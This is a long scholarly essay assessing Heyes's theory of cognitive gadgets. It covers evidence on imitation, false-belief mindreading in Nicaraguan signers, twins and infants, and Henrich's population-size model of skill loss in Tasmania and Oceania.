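There is a good case that people can learn to imitate through general-purpose learning if they have the right experiences. This gives the origin claim some support because many of those experiences come from other people, but a baby who watches her own hand is learning without anyone's help. To call imitation a cognitive gadget, Heyes also has to show that cultural selection improved it.

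### Selection between groups

Heyes asks readers to imagine two groups, X and Y, that have the same genes but different customs. Everyone can imitate, but most people in Y have an imitation mechanism with more links for whole-body movements. They copy dances, stalking and spear throwing more accurately than people in X. This helps them cooperate and pass on hunting and fighting techniques. Y therefore outgrows X, and its version of imitation spreads.

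This is a thought experiment, and Heyes acknowledges that measuring how reliably people pass such mechanisms on will take new kinds of research. Morin doubts that selection between groups is the right process, because it does not describe how better-documented mental tools spread. Arithmetic, meditation and the alphabet passed easily between societies. Whole societies did not adopt writing together, either. Merchants and clerics, for example, had different kinds of literacy.

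A defender could argue that groups were more isolated in the distant past. Morin considers this risky, because people have probably always married outside their groups, which would have carried knowledge between speakers of different languages. A defender could instead count one group copying another as group selection, but Morin argues that the theory would then lose its central claim, that culture evolves through changes in the membership of distinct groups.

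Imitation might be harder for a group to borrow than the alphabet if a child needs years of exchanges with other people to build a full set of links. But the robot experiment suggests that people can form new links quickly. A group that learned its neighbours' dance would acquire the links that go with it, without anyone changing groups.

Morin also sees a problem with the order of events in Heyes's account. Heyes says that cultural learning, including imitation, passes on information more faithfully than ordinary social learning does, which helps cultural selection work. But she also says that cultural selection produced cultural learning. Cultural evolution must therefore have begun with less faithful copying, and Morin asks what more faithful copying then added.

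He thinks traditions can survive without a special mechanism for copying. A learner who sees a technique many times, from several people, can learn it accurately even if each demonstration is unclear. People may also tend to make the same changes to what they learn, so their versions converge. Heyes herself uses repetition and multiple teachers to explain how children inherit cognitive gadgets. The more these methods can achieve, the less need there is for a specialised mechanism of imitation.

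Morin's last objection is that it takes specific evidence to show that imitation, language and mindreading evolved to transmit culture. People use language and mindreading to pass on traditions, but also to deal with matters that are soon forgotten. Similarly, birds use feathers to fly, but feathers also keep them warm and attract mates, so flight need not be the reason that feathers evolved.

### Culture-culture coevolution

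In *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Birch and Heyes (2020) suggest how the process could begin without specialised copying. They describe culture-culture coevolution, in which a culturally inherited mental mechanism adapts to its cultural surroundings and changes them, which allows the mechanism to evolve further. Unlike Henrich's culture-gene coevolution, this requires no genetic change.

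The proposal relies on a distinction between two kinds of cultural selection. In the slow kind, people with useful skills have more surviving children, who learn the skills from them. In the fast kind, a skill spreads because the people who have it attract more learners, whether or not they have more children. Fast selection can spread small improvements through a population within a generation.

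Birch and Heyes start from early human ancestors who, like other apes, could learn from one another through ordinary associative learning. They propose five steps:

1. Useful skills spread by slow selection. Children spent so long with their parents that they could learn in detail without a special ability to copy.
2. Children also learned from their parents whom to watch, by following their gaze. Parents who paid attention to the right people had more surviving children, so their habits of attention spread.
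3. From around 700,000 years ago, people could follow conscious rules about whom to learn from, such as choosing the toolmaker who makes the most symmetrical tools.
4. With these rules, learners could find the best experts and copy them closely. Experts now competed for learners, and fast selection began to improve skills.
5. Fast selection then improved mental mechanisms, including imitation and mindreading.

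In the fifth step, a child learns to imitate from many people, so the choice of group matters more than the choice of teacher. Parents who move between groups might follow a rule such as going where people look healthiest. If groups of good imitators cooperate better and know more, their members will tend to look healthier, which will attract more families. The members will also imitate the newcomers' children more accurately, which helps those children become good imitators. As the group grows, more of its members will come up with useful innovations, making it more attractive still.

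This explains how cultural evolution could start without faithful copying, since long exposure to parents takes its place at first. It is a less complete answer to Morin's question about what imitation added. In Birch and Heyes's sequence, people already copy experts closely in the fourth step, before specialised imitation develops in the fifth. Imitation would then have accelerated the process rather than made it possible. The proposal also does not exclude Morin's alternative, that good techniques of every kind passed between groups through ordinary contact.

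Evidence for the early steps comes partly from other animals. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some bottlenose dolphins wear sponges on their beaks while they search the sea floor for food. Daughters appear to learn the technique from their mothers, and some evidence suggests that mothers who use it have more offspring. If this is confirmed, it will be a living example of slow cultural selection. Evidence for the second step comes from experiments in which three- and four-year-olds preferred to learn from an adult whom other adults had been watching.

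The later steps are more speculative. Birch and Heyes infer the date of 700,000 years ago from stone tools that modern people need working memory to make, and they acknowledge that earlier humans may have made them differently. They offer a plausible mechanism for the fifth step, but no evidence that families chose groups with better imitators, or that the groups they chose differed in this ability. The case that people learn to imitate is therefore much stronger than the case that cultural selection shaped how they do it.

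## Mindreading: Nicaraguan signers, twins and infants

Beliefs are invisible, unlike the movements a child copies, so it is harder to understand how anyone could learn about them from other people. Many of Heyes's critics think her theory is weakest here. She argues that children learn to keep track of what people believe largely through talking, but these critics argue that infants do so before they can talk.

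### The false-belief test

Most of the evidence comes from versions of one test. A child watches a story, often acted out with dolls. Maya puts her toy car in a basket and goes outside. While she is away, her brother moves the car to a cupboard. When Maya comes back to get her car, where will she look?

Maya will look in the basket because she still thinks the car is there. The story needs her belief to be false. If the brother had left the car alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where the car was, without thinking about Maya. Most children fail the spoken version of the test until they are four or five. Before then, they tend to point to the cupboard.

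### Learning about minds through conversation

In *Science* in 2014, Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith proposed that children learn to read minds much as they learn to read print, with help from people who already know how. Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019) summarise the comparison in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, a critical review of Heyes's book. A mindreader recognises embarrassment from a blush, just as a reader recognises a word from marks on paper. Both skills develop slowly, take effort, rely on specialised parts of the brain and vary between cultures.

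These similarities can't show that anyone teaches mindreading. In an online exchange with Strickland and Jacob, Heyes says that the similarities only weaken the case for an instinct. Her evidence that mindreading is taught comes from research on what adults say to children about thoughts and feelings. Parents explain why a friend is crying or what Grandma thought was in the box, and they tend to talk about easier mental states, such as wanting, before harder ones, such as believing. Heyes doesn't think that they give lessons in mindreading or know that they are teaching it.

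Parents who talk more about the mind might have perceptive children for other reasons, including shared genes, so experiments are more informative. Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello showed three-year-olds objects that looked like one thing and turned out to be another. Children who talked with an adult about what the objects seemed to be and what they really were got better at false-belief tests, while children who saw the objects without discussion did not.

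### Two generations of Nicaraguan signers

Events in Nicaragua came close to an experiment that no one could run, in which children are kept from conversation about thoughts and beliefs for years. Deaf people there had no common language until the late 1970s, when schools in Managua began to bring deaf children together and the pupils created one. Nicaraguan Sign Language had very few signs for mental states when the first pupils learned it, but many more by the time a second cohort, about ten years younger, did.

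In a 2009 study, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared small groups from the two cohorts. They used a false-belief test that required little language, so that a limited vocabulary alone would not cause anyone to fail. The older signers, who were already adults, were less likely to pass than the younger ones.

Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, uses this result against two other accounts of how people learn to read minds. In one, children notice their own thoughts and assume that other people's work the same way. In the other, children act like scientists, forming theories about why people act as they do and testing them against what they see. Neither process requires talking about the mind. The older signers had had ten more years to examine their own thoughts and watch other people, so both accounts suggest that they should have done better than the younger ones.

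Pyers and Senghas tested the signers again about two years later. Those whose language had developed in the meantime had also become better at understanding false beliefs. Because this follow-up compares people with their earlier selves, a lasting difference between the cohorts is less likely to explain the result. The follow-up also shows that adults can still acquire the skill.

The study has two limits besides its small size. The older signers had learned a language that was less developed overall, so grammar or ease of communication might matter as much as words for thoughts. Failing a false-belief test also does not mean having no understanding of other minds. These adults had communicated with one another for years in a language they had helped to invent.

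They had also lived among hearing Nicaraguans who understood false beliefs, but this had not been enough for them to learn this themselves. That is a problem for the location claim, because a society can be full of people with a skill and still do little for someone who has no way to learn it from them.

### Samoa and Japan

If children learn to read minds through conversation, they should learn later where adults avoid talking about thoughts. Many people in the Pacific believe it is impossible, or at least very hard, to know what someone else thinks or feels. In Samoa, Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble (2013) found that most children did not pass a false-belief test until around age eight.

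However, the test itself might explain part of the delay. The psychologist Marco Del Giudice, in a commentary on Heyes's précis, points out that Mayer and Träuble raised this possibility themselves in a later paper. Children who rarely hear adults speculate about other people's thoughts may find it strange when an experimenter asks them to do it.

Frith describes research in which Japanese children passed spoken tests later than Western children did. When asked why a character had looked for his chocolate in the wrong place, they talked about where the chocolate was or what he had promised, rather than what he thought. But they were not delayed when they only had to point to show what he would do. This suggests that culture affected how the children explained the mistake more than whether they could predict it.

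The order in which children learn about other minds also differs between countries. Children in Australia and the United States usually understand that people can hold different beliefs before they understand that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it. Children in China and Iran usually learn these in the reverse order. Del Giudice notes that only two of the five tasks in the series typically switch order, and he sees this as variation in an otherwise stable sequence.

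Heyes thinks the differences may go much deeper. She accepts that every society has ways to predict, explain and regulate behaviour, but suggests some may differ as much as the writing systems that descend from ancient Mesopotamia and China. The evidence from children does not establish differences that large. A delay of several years shows that upbringing affects when children pass the test, but it is weaker evidence on whether the Samoans who eventually pass it have a different kind of mindreading.

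### What twins can show

Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers compare the two kinds of twins to estimate heritability, the proportion of the differences between people in a population that comes from genetic differences. A rough method is to measure how strongly a trait correlates within each kind of twin pair, then double the gap between the two correlations. If the test scores of identical twins correlate at 0.6 and those of fraternal twins at 0.4, heritability is about 40%. If the correlations are equal, it is about zero.

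Claire Hughes and colleagues (2005) gave a set of mindreading tests to 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins. Identical twins were no more alike in their scores than fraternal twins. Heyes concludes that genes contribute very little to differences in mindreading at that age and that learning contributes a great deal.

Del Giudice replies that this leaves out genes that affect both mindreading and verbal ability. Hughes and colleagues found no genetic influence specific to mindreading, but these shared genes accounted for about 15% of the variation in it. Other twin studies, of children and adults, have put the heritability of mindreading between 15% and 35%. Del Giudice also says that Heyes misreports a study of imitation in two-year-olds. She cites it as finding that identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, but the identical twins were significantly more alike, and the estimated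 heritability was 30%.

His more important objection is that even a heritability of zero would not show that people learn to read minds. Heritability concerns the differences between people, not the features they share. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but most people with fewer than two have lost one through injury or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is low. If natural selection had given everyone the same mindreading mechanism, the remaining differences between children would come mainly from their surroundings, as Hughes and colleagues found.

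A high heritability wouldn't prove that mindreading is an instinct either, as the case of dyslexia showed. Interest in chess and talent for it, for example, are 40% to 50% heritable in studies that Del Giudice cites. The twin study does support Heyes on the narrower point that children's surroundings make a large difference to how well they read minds at five, as we would expect if conversation is important. Other theories can accept that too.

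### Infants who seem to expect mistakes

The most serious challenge to Heyes's view comes from children too young for the spoken test. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-old infants a woman who hid a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. In some versions, the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. When she came back to look for it, the infants looked longer if she reached into the box that now held the toy than if she reached into the one where she had left it.

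Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants had expected the woman to act on her false belief. If so, infants understand false beliefs about three years before they pass the spoken test, and before they could have learned much about beliefs from conversation.

Victoria Southgate and colleagues looked for a more specific sign in two-year-olds, using an eye tracker to record where they looked just before a person acted. Most looked first towards the place where the person would wrongly expect to find an object, though the study had only 20 participants. Kaltefleiter (2022) cites this and seven other studies of anticipatory looking as evidence that two-year-olds or infants have some understanding of false beliefs.

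Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) adapted the method for chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes watched films in which a man saw someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was out of sight, the costumed figure left. When the man returned to search, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he would mistakenly expect to find the figure. No ape has had a conversation about beliefs, so if the apes understood the man's mistake, such conversation can't be necessary for understanding false beliefs.

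Heyes suggested that the apes might have been responding to simpler features of the films, such as colours and movements, and proposed a way to check. The same research group followed up her suggestion in 2017 and reported that these features did not explain the apes' behaviour. Heyes rejects this conclusion because, she says, the new films did not control for those features in the way she had proposed. She says she told the researchers this before they ran the study. She still welcomes the attempt as the kind of test her theory needs.

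### Failed replications

Much of the evidence from toddlers weakened when other laboratories repeated the experiments. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds with four measures of how well they understood false beliefs. The earlier results did not replicate for anticipatory looking or for a task in which toddlers communicated with an adult.

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, also failed to repeat the anticipatory-looking result in young children, although they did repeat it in adults. Many participants did not look ahead to the right place even during the practice scenes, when the person's belief was true.

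The same problem appeared when two laboratories repeated Southgate's experiment with 160 toddlers, eight times the original number. Two of the original researchers were on the team. Only about half of the toddlers looked towards the correct place, whether or not they had to take a false belief into account. This method therefore can't show whether toddlers understand beliefs, because it doesn't reliably get them to predict what a person will do.

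Researchers on both sides, including Baillargeon and Hannes Rakoczy, who worked on the 2018 study of 66 toddlers, have since joined ManyBabies 2, which runs the same experiment in many laboratories. According to *ManyBabies 2*, LMU Munich's page about its part in the project, the project studies whether children aged one to three already have a spontaneous understanding of other minds.

The project's first experiment, which the team described in a 2021 preprint, tests whether toddlers and adults expect someone who knows where an object is to act differently from someone who doesn't. This is a sensible place to start, but even a clear success would leave the main dispute open, because the experiment doesn't involve false beliefs. Someone who is merely ignorant might look anywhere, whereas someone with a false belief will look in a particular wrong place. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017)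 warn that young children could pass some of the supposed false-belief tasks by tracking only who knows and who doesn't.

A more recent experiment is harder to explain in that way. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), toddlers watched a character who wanted a particular toy, and two others who each opened a box. If the two had seen the toys change places, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box that now held the wanted toy. If they hadn't, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the toy's original box. The toddlers apparently favoured whoever meant to help, even if the attempt failed.

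Ignorance alone would give the toddlers no reason to prefer either box. They might still have used a rule of thumb, such as that people reach for things where they last saw them, rather than an idea of belief. But they would have had to use the rule to judge what someone was trying to do, which is already much of mindreading. Other promising results have failed to replicate, so independent researchers need to repeat this one before we can rely on it much.

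### One system, two systems or none

Researchers who accept at least some of the infant findings explain them in different ways:

- **One system.** Infants have the same mindreading mechanism as adults. Younger children fail the spoken test for other reasons. They may be unable to stop their own knowledge of where the toy is from intruding, or may misunderstand what the experimenter wants to know.
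- **Two systems.** A fast, efficient mechanism keeps track of other people's mental states from early in life. A slower one, which develops later, supports deliberate reasoning and talk about beliefs.
- **Submentalizing.** This is Heyes's term for general-purpose processes that only look like mindreading. An infant may look longer because a scene combines colours, shapes and movements in an unfamiliar way, and not because someone has acted against a belief.

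Strickland and Jacob defend the one-system view, while Frith prefers two systems. Frith and Heyes therefore disagree about infants, although they wrote the 2014 article together.

Frith's evidence comes mostly from adults. Some autistic adults answer questions about false beliefs correctly but don't shift their gaze in advance to where a mistaken person will go. Doing a second task at the same time makes deliberate mindreading harder but doesn't disrupt people's automatic tendency to register what someone else can see. These findings suggest that quick responses and considered answers depend on different mechanisms.

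Jacob answers that one mechanism could produce both patterns. Autistic adults may have the ability but use it only when a question prompts them to. A second task may interfere only with harder problems, whichever mechanism solves them. For example, taking account of what someone can see is easier than working out how it looks from where they stand.

Heyes says that her theory is compatible with both the two-system view and submentalizing, and incompatible only with the one-system view. That is true of deliberate mindreading, which people could learn from others whatever infants do. But the two-system view may be harder to reconcile with her theory than she suggests. If infants inherit a mechanism dedicated to tracking mental states, the genetic starter kit contains something specific to minds, not just an interest in faces and a good general ability to learn.

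Submentalizing avoids that drawback, but it has to explain each new experiment separately. The failed replications have made this easier, because there are fewer reliable results to explain. They don't particularly favour submentalizing, though, because an experiment that doesn't measure what its designers hoped is compatible with any theory.

### Do children need mindreading to learn from others?

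Strickland and Jacob think the comparison with print fails for a more basic reason. Many societies have had no writing, but there is no known society whose healthy adults can't attribute beliefs, intentions and desires to others. They also argue that children can't acquire mindreading through cultural learning, because all cultural learning already depends on understanding what others intend to communicate. When a father points at a bird and says "heron", his daughter has to realise that he means to tell her something and that it's about the bird.

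Heyes denies that learning from others must begin this way. She has spent much of her career studying how animals and people learn from others without anyone intending to teach, and she is more optimistic that children can learn some language before they read minds. She calls her account a bootstrapping story and admits that, from a distance, bootstrapping looks a lot like circularity.

The account can avoid the circle if the early steps require less mindreading than the later ones. In her précis, Heyes draws on the philosopher Richard Moore, who argues that simple communication requires only some grasp of what people are trying to do and what they have seen. The girl can follow her father's finger and connect the word with the bird, then learn from later conversations that people sometimes have false beliefs. The older Nicaraguan signers fit this explanation, because they had learned to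 communicate without mastering the false-belief test.

Nichols and colleagues think Heyes neglects joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to something together, when she explains how gadgets develop. Heyes does discuss how infants come to follow another person's gaze. She thinks they learn to do it because looking where an adult looks often leads to something interesting. Her critics think this reduces a shared experience to a chain of stimuli and responses.

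The anthropologist Dan Sperber raises a different problem in the exchange with Strickland and Jacob. A child learning to read print can already sort shapes into kinds and only has to learn to sort new ones. But to understand that Leila believes the cat is on the mat, a child must be able to represent another representation. Sperber likens teaching a creature that lacks this ability to teaching colour vision to an animal that sees in black and white, and he knows of no account of how the ability could be taught.

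Language may offer part of an explanation. Some researchers think that children learn to represent beliefs by mastering sentences in which one statement sits inside another, such as "Leila thinks that the cat is on the mat". The whole sentence can be true even if the cat is in the garden. But Sperber thinks that children need mindreading to learn language. If he is right, conversation can greatly improve mindreading but can't create it.

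### Instincts that learn

Most of these arguments treat learning and inheritance as competing explanations. *Cognitive instincts versus cognitive gadgets*, by Roige and Carruthers, calls this a fallacy. Evidence that children learn to read minds would refute the claim that they inherit a fully specified instinct for it, but not the claim that they inherit a system for learning about minds, since that system would also need experience.

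Mindreading could be like food preferences, beginning with a basic inherited ability that needs learning to develop fully. Del Giudice notes that newborns already prefer sweet tastes to bitter ones, and then spend years learning what to eat from the people around them. Cuisines differ greatly as a result, even though the learning builds on an inborn preference.

Heyes concedes that a theory of this kind can accommodate all the evidence of learning in her book. But she thinks a theory flexible enough to fit any result after the fact deserves less credit than one that predicts a result nobody yet knows, and she tries to make her own hypotheses predictive in this way. She can reasonably ask the same of her critics, but that doesn't show they are wrong. People may well inherit a partial preparation for learning about minds, even if it is hard to test for.

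Two other commentators on Heyes's précis, Gian Domenico Iannetti and Giorgio Vallortigara, argue that such preparation exists and that learning could hardly work without it. They call it a prior, a built-in assumption that directs learning but leaves room for error. Chicks, for instance, approach anything that looks roughly like a hen's head, even the face of a polecat. A more exact template might keep a chick from recognizing its own mother.

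Iannetti and Vallortigara's human evidence comes from recordings of brain activity in babies one to four days old. Simple face-like patterns produced stronger responses when they were upright than when they were upside down, in areas that largely overlap with those adults use to process faces. The response was weaker in the older babies, but it should have been stronger if exposure to faces had created it. They take this as a sign that the brain begins with a crude template and then adjusts to real faces.

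Heyes agrees with her critics that babies are born with a preference for faces. This preference helps infants find people to learn from, but it contains no information about beliefs. To undermine her account of mindreading, her critics would need good evidence that infants also have innate expectations about what people think or know. The infant experiments were supposed to provide that evidence.

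Heyes argues that every child still has to learn mindreading, despite its usefulness, because minds and customs change too fast for genes that speed up the learning to spread. Such genes might become more common in a stable period, but once customs changed, the people who carried them would be slower to adapt.

In *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, Brown doubts that gadgets would adapt this quickly. A bow and arrow is easy to modify because people can see how it works and can change one part without disturbing much else. Nobody can inspect a mindreading mechanism in the same way, and it is closely connected with the rest of the mind, so a change could do damage elsewhere. Brown thinks a gadget is more like a forelimb than a bow in these respects, and would evolve about as slowly as a forelimb. She does not think this refutes Heyes, whose case rests mainly on experiments, but it does weaken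 Heyes's explanation of why the genes have not caught up.

### How much of the claim survives

Heyes has a good case that people need conversation to reason competently about false beliefs by the usual age. The Nicaraguan follow-up and the training experiment support this directly, and neither depends on how the dispute about infants is resolved. This need for conversation also supports the origin claim, since much of what a five-year-old knows about minds has come from other people.

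She has not shown that children begin without any inherited preparation for understanding minds. The failed replications removed some of the best evidence for such preparation, but the looking-time studies and Woo's experiment still support it, and an inherited system that learns would fit the Nicaraguan results as well as a gadget does. These studies also don't show that cultural selection improved mindreading over the generations. The younger signers come closest to an example, because they inherited a language that their predecessors had made and became better mindreaders by using it. But people built that richer language within a few years, without one group having to outcompete another.

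## Tasmania and the Pacific islands: population size and the loss of skills

The younger Nicaraguan signers built on what earlier signers knew, but communities can also lose knowledge from earlier generations. The example researchers discuss most is Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising water filled the 200-kilometre-wide Bass Strait. The Tasmanians then lived in isolation until Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century.

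In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argued that the Tasmanians lost some of their most difficult skills because isolation left them with too few people to learn from. He assumed that they were as intelligent as anyone else. If he is right, a population can become less capable without any change in individual brains, which would be good evidence for the idea of a collective brain. But archaeologists disagree about whether this happened.

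### What the Tasmanians stopped making

The clearest loss is bone tools, which Tasmanians were making at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 500 years later, and no European observer mentioned seeing one.

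Fish bones disappear at about the same time. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish probably supplied about a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat, and only seals supplied more. By 3,800 years ago, there were no fish bones at any site on the island. Europeans later wrote that Tasmanians were astonished at how many fish the visitors caught, and disgusted at the thought of eating them. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the old bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich objects that people went on leaving seal bones at these sites long after the fish bones stopped.

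He suspects that the Tasmanians also lost warm clothing, because people probably made it with some of the bone tools. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians wore wallaby skins slung over their shoulders and spread grease or ochre on their skin. People in southern Australia wrapped themselves in possum-skin cloaks.

Henrich is less certain about the rest of his list, which includes nets, fishhooks, barbed spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs. He says only that the Tasmanians had probably lost these or never developed them, and he finds either possibility puzzling because people across the strait had them all. He puts the whole Tasmanian toolkit at about 24 items. But stone tools became smaller and finer during the same period, so Henrich has to explain why some skills improved while others vanished.

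### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich's model follows one skill, such as making fishing nets, in a group of N people who can learn from one another. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Whether the group's average skill rises or falls depends on how far ahead that expert is and how much people lose in copying.

1. The best person in a large group tends to be further above average than the best person in a small one, just as the tallest of 1,000 people is usually taller than the tallest of ten. In the model, the expert's average lead is b × ln N. Here b measures how widely learners' results vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which rises by about 0.69 whenever N doubles.
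2. Most learners end up worse than the expert. The most common shortfall is a, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. But a few learners surpass the expert, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. Henrich describes the results with a lopsided curve called a Gumbel distribution, in which these unusually good results make the average shortfall a little smaller than a. It is a − 0.577b.
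3. The expert's lead minus the average shortfall gives the change in the group's average skill per generation:

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The skill therefore improves only if N is greater than a threshold, N*:

N* = exp(a/b − 0.577)

Suppose we score net-makers in points, with a equal to 8 points and b equal to 1 point. The group needs about 1,674 learners to keep its average score steady. With 4,000 learners, the average rises by about 0.87 points per generation. With 1,000, it falls by about 0.52 points, because the expert is not far enough ahead to make up for what the learners lose.

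Skills that are easier to copy have a lower threshold. If a is 6 points instead of 8, about 227 learners are enough, and a group of 1,000 will keep improving. Henrich uses this to explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved while more difficult technologies disappeared.

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Men and women did different work, and Henrich assumes that no children and few older people would have taken up new techniques. He therefore estimates that 800 to 1,000 people were learning any one skill. Before the sea rose, their ancestors belonged to a larger network that reached into southern Australia. But nobody knows how large that network was, or what a and b were for any Tasmanian skill, so the calculation shows only how isolation could have destroyed a skill.

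Small groups can also lose skills through bad luck, for example if the only family that makes canoes dies out. Henrich doubts that luck explains the Tasmanian record, because it would not affect mainly difficult skills, and because someone could have reinvented a useful tool over the next few thousand years. In his model, reinvention doesn't help for long, because the next generation copies the inventor imperfectly and the group is too small to make up the loss.

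As long as *a*, *b* and *N* stay the same, the group gains or loses the same amount in every generation. Henrich expects a decline to stop once people have fallen back on techniques that are easier to copy. By the same logic, progress would stop if better techniques were harder to copy. In the example, 4,000 learners would reach their limit when *a* rose to about 8.9 points. In the model, improvement speeds up only if the population grows or people get better at learning, which is why it matters that AI systems can be copied.

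### Numbers, accuracy and variety

Muthukrishna and Henrich use the model to explain innovation more generally. They identify three influences, one for each term in the formula:

- Sociality (N) is the number of people someone can learn from, which depends on connections as well as population. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite findings that denser cities are more innovative, and that the number of new patents rises faster than a city's population.
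- Fidelity of transmission is how accurately people copy one another. Greater fidelity means a smaller a. Good teachers, a long childhood and writing all increase it, and so does finding a simpler way to do the same job.
- Variation (b) is how much people's versions of a skill differ. Most changes make things worse, but a society can benefit from the few improvements if learners choose carefully whom to copy. Muthukrishna and Henrich suggest that societies get more variation when they tolerate unusual behaviour and make failure less costly. They cite evidence that forgiving bankruptcy laws and unemployment insurance lead more people to start businesses.

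These factors interact. Closer connections between people can reduce variation, for example when everyone copies the same early success. A larger population makes little difference to a skill so simple that almost anyone can copy it accurately.

In the formula, doubling the population adds about 0.69b to the gain per generation, whether it grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. Reducing a by b has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. If the net-makers' typical shortfall were 4 points instead of 8, a group of only 31 could maintain the skill.

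In the model behind the collective brain, a modest improvement in how well people learn can be worth more than a large increase in their number. This counts against using the idea to argue that better individual minds would hardly speed up progress. It doesn't refute the bottleneck claim, because the parameter a depends on the skill and the teaching as well as on the learner's brain. The formula also follows only one skill at a time, so it leaves out inventions that combine existing ideas. A larger population has more ideas to combine, so population size may matter more than the formula suggests.

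### Tools on other islands

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because they had better options in their climate, such as hunting seals and greasing their skin. Henrich tests this by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. They too ate seals, birds and shellfish, but they also fished with nets and barbed spears, sewed capes from animal skins and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps.

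Fuegians outnumbered Tasmanians by at least two to one and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that climate alone explains the Tasmanian toolkit, but the two places differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that population size explains it.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared ten groups of Pacific islanders around the time of early contact with Europeans. They counted the tools each group used to gather food from the sea, and the parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever had 16. Larger populations generally had more tools and more complicated ones, and so did islands with more contact with others. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71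 kinds of tool, while the group with the fewest had 13.

Ten groups is a small sample, but a larger study of farmers and herders had a similar result. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, examined 40 groups from Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools for getting and producing food, and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. Rainfall and temperature, which the team used to estimate the risk of food shortages, did not explain the pattern.

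### Hunter-gatherers do not fit the pattern

The Tasmanians were hunter-gatherers, though, and studies of hunter-gatherers have produced different results. In an earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups, Mark Collard and other colleagues found no effect of population size, but groups had more elaborate tools where the environment made their food supply riskier. A later study of hunter-gatherers in North America between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries also found evidence that risk mattered, according to *Tool use as adaptation*. This makes sense if people put more effort into specialised equipment when a failed hunt could mean starvation.

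Kline and Boyd argue that such studies do not test the model, because they cover groups on continents and lack data on contact between those groups. The model concerns everyone who shares information, and a census of one group may miss most of those people. Collard and colleagues answer that they used the same kind of raw population estimates for farmers and still found an effect. Missing data on contact therefore seems unlikely to explain why the results differ.

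Their answer is reasonable but not decisive. If hunter-gatherers learn from many people outside their own group, a census could be a worse measure for them than for farmers. There is some evidence that the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay learn from people well beyond their own bands.

Collard and colleagues suggest three other explanations. Risk may matter more than population for hunter-gatherers. Hunter-gatherers may also have stronger customs of sharing information, which could make up for small numbers. Finally, population may matter only above a certain size. The largest hunter-gatherer group in their data had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming groups were much larger.

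Even among farmers, a correlation does not show that larger populations caused better technology, because better tools may have fed more people. Read and Andersson (2019), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, think the evidence from anthropology and ecology points more towards technology increasing population. Larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who can spend years practising one craft. This may be why their tools are more complicated, rather than because a larger population is more likely to include someone exceptionally gifted.

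Attempts to apply the model to the distant past have also had mixed results. In 2009 Adam Powell and colleagues used a version of the model to explain why art, projectile weapons and other signs of modern human behaviour appeared at different times in different regions. In their simulations, migration between groups had the same effect as a larger population.

They used genetic data to estimate when each region became as densely populated as Europe was when these signs appeared there. In *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) point out that the estimated dates matched the appearance of these signs in Africa and the Levant but not in much of Asia. Newer genetic estimates suggest that modern behaviour reached Europe when its population was unusually low.

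### Was there a decline in Tasmania?

The anthropologist Dwight Read criticised Henrich's account of Tasmania soon after it appeared. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for their needs. In his view, people are more likely to abandon a skill because they have changed how they get food or adopted a different technology than because they have run out of experts. They also have to consider whether a skill is worth the time it takes to learn.

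The dispute resumed ten years later, when Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People made these points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. Tasmanians continued to do things that were harder to learn, such as weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters and performing a large repertoire of songs and dances. If isolation had destroyed the most difficult skills, these should have disappeared before bone points did.

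The two sides can describe the same society very differently. Vaesen and colleagues, for example, include seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult things that Tasmanians made, while Henrich calls Tasmanian boats crude canoe-rafts and says that women had to swim alongside to pull them through cold water.

The comparison with the mainland is also in doubt. Henrich wrote that Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all the Tasmanians' tools and hundreds more. Collard and Vaesen's team replied that researchers have counted the tools of four Aboriginal populations, and that none of the four had hundreds.

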